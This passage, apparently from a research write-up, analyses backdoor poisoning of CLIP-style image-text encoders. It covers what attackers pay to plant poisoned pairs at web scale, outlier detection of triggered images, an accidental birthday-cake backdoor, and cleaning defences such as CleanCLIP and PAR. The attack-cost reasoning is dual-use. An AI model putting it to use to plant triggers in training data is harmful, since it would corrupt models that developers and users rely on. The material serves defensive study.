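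Developers have only a weak incentive to run the stricter check. When *DataComp* removed near-duplicates from a pool of 128 million pairs, 30 to 100 million remained, depending on the threshold, and accuracy rose. But once a similarity filter was applied, deduplication barely improved accuracy, and the strictest threshold lowered it. Efficiency is another reason to remove similar images. *CLIP-CID* (2024) dropped 43.7% of LAION-400M by balancing groups of similar images and reports that performance held up. Both studies measured accuracy on clean images, and neither counted how many poisoned pairs would have remained.

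### Planting pairs without seeing the dataset

An attacker with a published list of addresses knows which images are in the dataset and can wait for someone to download them. Attackers can't be sure what a private dataset contains. For example, OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs it used for CLIP, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't check whether a given page is among them. They usually don't know the crawl dates either. Wikipedia is an exception because its text snapshots follow a documented schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have made it into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles, before allowing for blocked accounts and limits on editing.

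Developers also train on random samples. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) drew about 15 million pairs from MetaCLIP's 2.2 billion for its smaller experiments, and *Aligning by Misaligning* (2025) drew a billion from LAION-5B. If each full dataset contained 300 poisoned pairs, the first sample would include about two on average and the second about 51. Sampling leaves the poison rate unchanged, so it matters only to an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs. To expect 300 in the 15-million-pair sample, that attacker would need 44,000 in the full dataset.

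Random losses add little to the cost if pairs survive independently. An attacker who places enough pairs for an average of 330 to survive has about a 95% chance of keeping at least 300. The larger risk is losing many pairs at once, because a crawler may skip a whole website or a developer may block it. Placing ten times as many pairs on that site doesn't help, and using more sites raises the price per pair.

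Few attackers could afford to test an attack in advance. *DataComp* reports that training one model at its largest scale, with 12.8 billion pairs seen, took 81 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 41,000 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, one test run would cost over 50 times the $750 needed to poison 0.01% of 5 billion images. An attacker can query a public encoder after its release, but if the attack failed, the results would give little indication of whether the poisoned pairs never entered the training set or were too few to work.

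### Costs that fall and costs that rise

An attacker pays less than a cent per controllable image in the LAION datasets, compared with 38 cents in Conceptual Captions, because a single domain tends to host more of a larger dataset's images. Larger crawls also reach more obscure pages, so an attacker can plant content in more places, and each is more likely to be crawled.

The search for broader data may raise the share of poisoned pairs that survive filtering, though that share doesn't depend on dataset size in any simple way. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 10 billion pairs for ten epochs and on 100 billion for one. With the larger set, accuracy at locating photographs of household objects from around the world rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. They also found that quality filters removed some of the cultural diversity that made the extra data useful, which gives developers a reason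 to filter less. But training for a single epoch works against the attacker, because the model trains on each surviving pair once instead of ten times.

A full-scale rehearsal takes more compute as the amount of training grows. An attacker can rehearse on 3 million pairs in about 100 GPU-hours, but then has to guess the scaling exponent to plan for 5 billion. An attacker who can find enough suitable pairs may instead simply pay $750 for the number that a constant poisoning rate would require.

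## Finding and removing a fixed number of poisoned pairs

If 300 poisoned pairs are enough at any scale, the developers of a 5-billion-pair dataset have to find the same 300 among about 1,700 times as many clean pairs as the developers of a 3-million-pair one. Suppose a detector flags a share *t* of the poisoned pairs and a share *f* of the clean ones. The poisoned share of everything it flags is then

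$$\text{precision} = \frac{tk}{tk + f(N-k)}$$

The table assumes a detector that catches every poisoned pair (*t* = 1) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Training pairs | Clean pairs flagged | Poisoned share of flagged pairs if *k* = 300 | Poisoned share if *r* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 30,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 400 million | 4 million | 75 in a million | 1% |
| 5 billion | 50 million | 6 in a million | 1% |

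At five seconds per pair, one person could check all the flagged pairs in the smallest dataset in about 42 hours, but would need about 35 years of full-time work to check those in the largest.

Developers can also discard everything the detector flags without checking it, which makes low precision matter much less. If the relationship that Udandarao and colleagues found between accuracy and concept frequency holds, losing a random 1% of the data would lower accuracy by about 0.4% of the gain from a tenfold increase in data. Curation pipelines already discard far more. But the detector wouldn't remove pairs at random, and one that looks for unusual images may remove a larger share of the rare subjects that large datasets are supposed to add.

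For a developer who discards everything flagged, the number of poisoned pairs the detector misses matters more than its precision. If it catches 95%, an attacker has to get 6,000 pairs into the dataset for 300 to remain. In a dataset of 5 billion pairs, that is still only about one in 800,000. An attack that needs to poison 0.01% of the dataset, whatever its size, would have to insert 10 million pairs.

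### Poisoned images as outliers

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, get close to this hypothetical detector on small datasets. They first train CLIP on the untrusted data. They then compare each image's vector with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs, and measure the distance $d_{16}$ to its 16th nearest neighbour. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, divides this distance by the same distance for each of the neighbours and averages the results:

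$$\text{SLOF}(q) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{NN}_{16}(q)}\frac{d_{16}(q)}{d_{16}(o)}$$

An ordinary image is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, so it scores near 1. An image in a sparser region scores higher.

The method works because training on a backdoor gathers the triggered images into a tight cluster far from the clean ones. A poisoned image has many close neighbours from the same attack in the whole dataset, but a random batch usually contains none of them, so its nearest neighbours there are distant clean images. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. With 300 poisoned pairs among 5 billion, the average falls to about 0.0001. Dilution therefore doesn't make a poisoned image look less isolated, provided that the encoder has learned the trigger.

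Huang and colleagues report detection accuracy as AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. These are their results for a patch trigger and a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Poison rate | AUC, distance to 16th neighbour | AUC, SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.75% | 99.86% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 99.87% |
| 10% | 95.39% | 63.00% |
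| 10%, using 256 neighbours | 100% | 99.99% |

The scores fail first at high poisoning rates, where a poisoned image's nearest neighbours include other poisoned images. Even the lowest rate in the table is about 1,700 times the rate of 300 poisoned pairs among 5 billion.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, catching 95% of the patched images meant flagging 0.25% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 5 billion pairs, that false-positive rate would flag about 12.5 million clean pairs. The rate was much higher for some other attacks and encoders. It was 11% when the attacker patched only images whose captions already named the target class, and 23% for ordinary patch poisoning at a rate of 0.1% with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers use a ResNet-50 for detection and then train any encoder they like on the filtered data.

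They also tested two larger datasets. For the patch at a 0.01% poison rate, detection AUC was 99.5% on Conceptual 12M and 93.7% on RedCaps, a collection of captioned images from Reddit. Both tests held the poison rate constant, so they don't show how detection changes when more clean data are added to a fixed number of poisoned pairs.

Huang and colleagues discarded the highest-scoring 10% of pairs in Conceptual Captions and retrained from scratch, which cut the patch's success rate from 100% to zero. Removing 1% was enough for the patch. Two of the other attacks still partly worked after the 10% cut. A photographic filter used as a trigger succeeded on 9.6% of images, and a combination of three triggers with different targets succeeded on 15%. Those attacks used about 2,300 poisoned pairs each, so a detector that missed even 2% would have left dozens in the training data.

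Accuracy on clean images fell only from 16.6% to 16.4%, averaged over nine attacks. Some of the discarded pairs already had no value, such as captions paired with a notice that the image was no longer available.

### Running the detector on billions of pairs

Huang and colleagues scored 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. Dead links had made the rest of the dataset unavailable. The work should grow in proportion to the dataset, because each image is compared with a batch of fixed size. Their compute figures are consistent with this. Running all the detection methods they compared took 16 GPU-hours per attack on Conceptual Captions and 64 on Conceptual 12M. At one GPU-hour per 2.3 million pairs, scoring 5 billion pairs would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, which is 23 days on four GPUs or a little over four hours on 512.

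The 15 minutes don't include training the encoder that produces the vectors, which took about 100 GPU-hours. At the same rate per pair, 5 billion pairs would need over 200,000 GPU-hours. Even a developer who already planned to train on the full dataset would have to train again after filtering, so the defence roughly doubles the compute used for training.

Training the detection encoder on a sample would take less compute, but it only works if the attack needs a constant rate of poisoning. At a rate of 0.01%, a random 10 million of the 5 billion pairs would contain 1,000 poisoned ones, enough for the encoder to learn the trigger. If the whole dataset contains only 300, the sample would contain 0.6 on average, and there is no reason to expect an encoder that hasn't learned the trigger to separate triggered images from the others. A small detection encoder could fail for a similar reason even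 when trained on the full dataset. If larger encoders learn backdoors from fewer examples, the final model might learn a trigger that the ResNet-50 didn't.

### An accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues ranked the images in the original Conceptual Captions by outlier score and found, at the top of the list, a group of similar pictures of birthday cakes, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these pairs, about 0.03% of the dataset, and nobody seems to have planted them as an attack.

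Huang and colleagues tested whether the cake pictures acted as a backdoor by using optimisation to search for a pattern that would move any image's vector close to the cake caption. On their own model, the pattern they recovered made 92% of ImageNet test images match the caption. The same search on a ResNet-50 model that the OpenCLIP project had trained on Conceptual 12M and released found a pattern that succeeded 99% of the time. As a control, they searched twice for a pattern that would produce "great white shark", and got success rates of 45% and 13%. But the control searches started from random values, while the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, which may explain some of the gap.

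This is weak evidence that a small, consistent set of pairs keeps its effect in a larger corpus, because Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the cake pairs Conceptual 12M contains. It may have the same 798, in which case their share fell about fourfold without weakening the effect, or it may have the same share, which would be 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. A birthday cake is also a real object that appears in other photographs with true captions, so an encoder could respond to it for reasons that don't apply to an arbitrary checkerboard. The finding does show that repetition in ordinary web data can produce something like a backdoor without an attacker.

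### Cleaning a model after training

A developer who can't find the poisoned pairs can try to remove the backdoor from the finished model. Bansal and colleagues' defence, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs with CLIP's usual loss and a self-supervised loss. The self-supervised loss pulls the vectors of an image and an altered copy of that image together, and does the same for captions. Matching a picture to its altered copy trains the encoder to represent what the picture shows, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's caption.

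Every model in the table had an attack success rate above 95% before cleaning.

| Poisoned pairs | Training pairs | Poison rate | Attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 24.66% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 10.91% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 3.66% |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 2.38% |

In the first three rows, success rates were near-perfect before cleaning, which hid a difference between the models. After cleaning, less of the backdoor remained in those trained on more data. Doubling the clean data from 1.5 to 3 million pairs cut the remaining success rate by 29%. By interpolation between the rows for 1,500 and 300 poisoned pairs, halving the poison at 3 million would have cut it by about 27%. Doubling the clean data therefore had about the same effect as halving the poison would have, as a constant-rate law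 predicts.

I wouldn't rely much on this result. The paper reports only one model per setting and gives conflicting accounts of the weight on the self-supervised loss, which matters because increasing that weight reduced the 24.66% to about 14%. The encoders trained on more data had also learned better features, which may make cleaning work better regardless of the backdoor's strength.

Labelled data worked even better. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures brought the success rate below 0.3% in all five models.

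Both methods need clean data, which is easier to get when poisoned pairs are rare. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from a 3-million-pair dataset with 300 poisoned pairs would contain ten of them on average. The same-sized sample from a 5-billion-pair dataset with 300 poisoned pairs would contain 0.006 on average, so more than 99% of such samples would have none. If attacks need only a constant number of poisoned pairs, developers of very large datasets can get a clean fine-tuning set with little effort by sampling at random.

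### Backdoors that resist cleaning

CleanCLIP is much less effective on some models. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained some models with CLIP's loss alone and others with an added self-supervised loss. Several later variants of CLIP use this added loss because it improves accuracy. The training sets had 3 million pairs with 1,500 poisoned, or 6 million with 3,000. After trying many learning rates, they picked the most accurate version of each model among those in which the backdoor worked no more than 5% of the time.

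| Pretraining loss | Training pairs | Accuracy before cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 3 million | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| CLIP's loss | 6 million | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| With self-supervised loss | 3 million | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| With self-supervised loss | 6 million | 23.86% | 13.05% |

Removing the backdoor did not reduce accuracy in the models trained with CLIP's loss alone, but the larger self-supervised model lost almost half its accuracy. This is likely because CleanCLIP relies on the self-supervised loss to change the model, and a model that already has a low self-supervised loss with the backdoor in place will change little. The models trained with the self-supervised loss also used batches of 128 instead of 256, so they received twice as many updates, which may have strengthened the backdoor.

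It isn't clear whether backdoors are harder to remove from models trained on more data. With the added loss, cleaning reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points at 3 million pairs and 10.8 at 6 million. With CLIP's loss alone, the drop didn't grow. Verma and colleagues also doubled the poison count along with the data, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Bansal and colleagues, who held the count fixed, saw the opposite trend. None of these comparisons varies training length alone.

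Another hint comes from two studies that used fine-tuning to add backdoors to models pretrained on 400 million pairs, then tried to remove them. After Bansal and colleagues cleaned their model, the backdoor still worked 17% of the time, more than twice as often as in the model they had trained themselves on 3 million pairs. When Verma and colleagues cleaned a similar model, it lost 17% of its accuracy, even though they had poisoned it using only CLIP's loss. A backdoor added by fine-tuning may be easier or harder to remove than one learned during pretraining, so these results don't establish how well a billion-pair encoder would retain a backdoor from its original data.

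### Encoder size and newer defences

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) tried to remove poisoning from two OpenAI encoders, a ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-B/32. They had poisoned both by fine-tuning on 400,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned pairs. Their own method, PAR, pushes the model's vectors a set distance away from those of the poisoned model while CLIP's loss preserves the match between images and texts. The table shows how often each trigger still worked after cleaning with 250,000 pairs.

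| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Faint stripes over the image | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles over the image | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Text watermark | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

Some backdoors survived cleaning better in the larger encoder, ViT-B/32, and others worse. The triangles and the watermark survived better there, but they had also worked more often there before cleaning. The two encoders differ in architecture as well as size, and Singh and colleagues tuned PAR on the ResNet-50. They report that PAR also works on ViT-L/14, which is larger than both, and on a SigLIP model. The choice of trigger mattered more than the encoder. Replacing random noise with stripes in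 the same kind of patch raised the success rate after CleanCLIP from 14.5% to 62.3% on one encoder and from 6.4% to 86.8% on the other. Singh and colleagues think this is because CleanCLIP's image alterations include noise but nothing like stripes.

When Singh and colleagues ran PAR on ViT-B/32 with 500,000 computer-generated pairs instead of real ones, the striped patch's success rate fell to 3.7%, but ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 59.8% before cleaning to 48%. A company that has paid for a large training run may not accept that loss to remove a backdoor it only suspects.

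RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are designed to stop the model from learning the backdoor during training. In Huang and colleagues' tests on 2.3 million pairs, both reduced the patch's success rate to 0.1% or less, but targeted poisoning still succeeded every time. On larger datasets, they tested only SafeCLIP's detection step, which reached an AUC of 89% for the patch on Conceptual 12M and 26% for the photographic filter. These tests therefore don't show how well either defence would protect a full training run at that scale.
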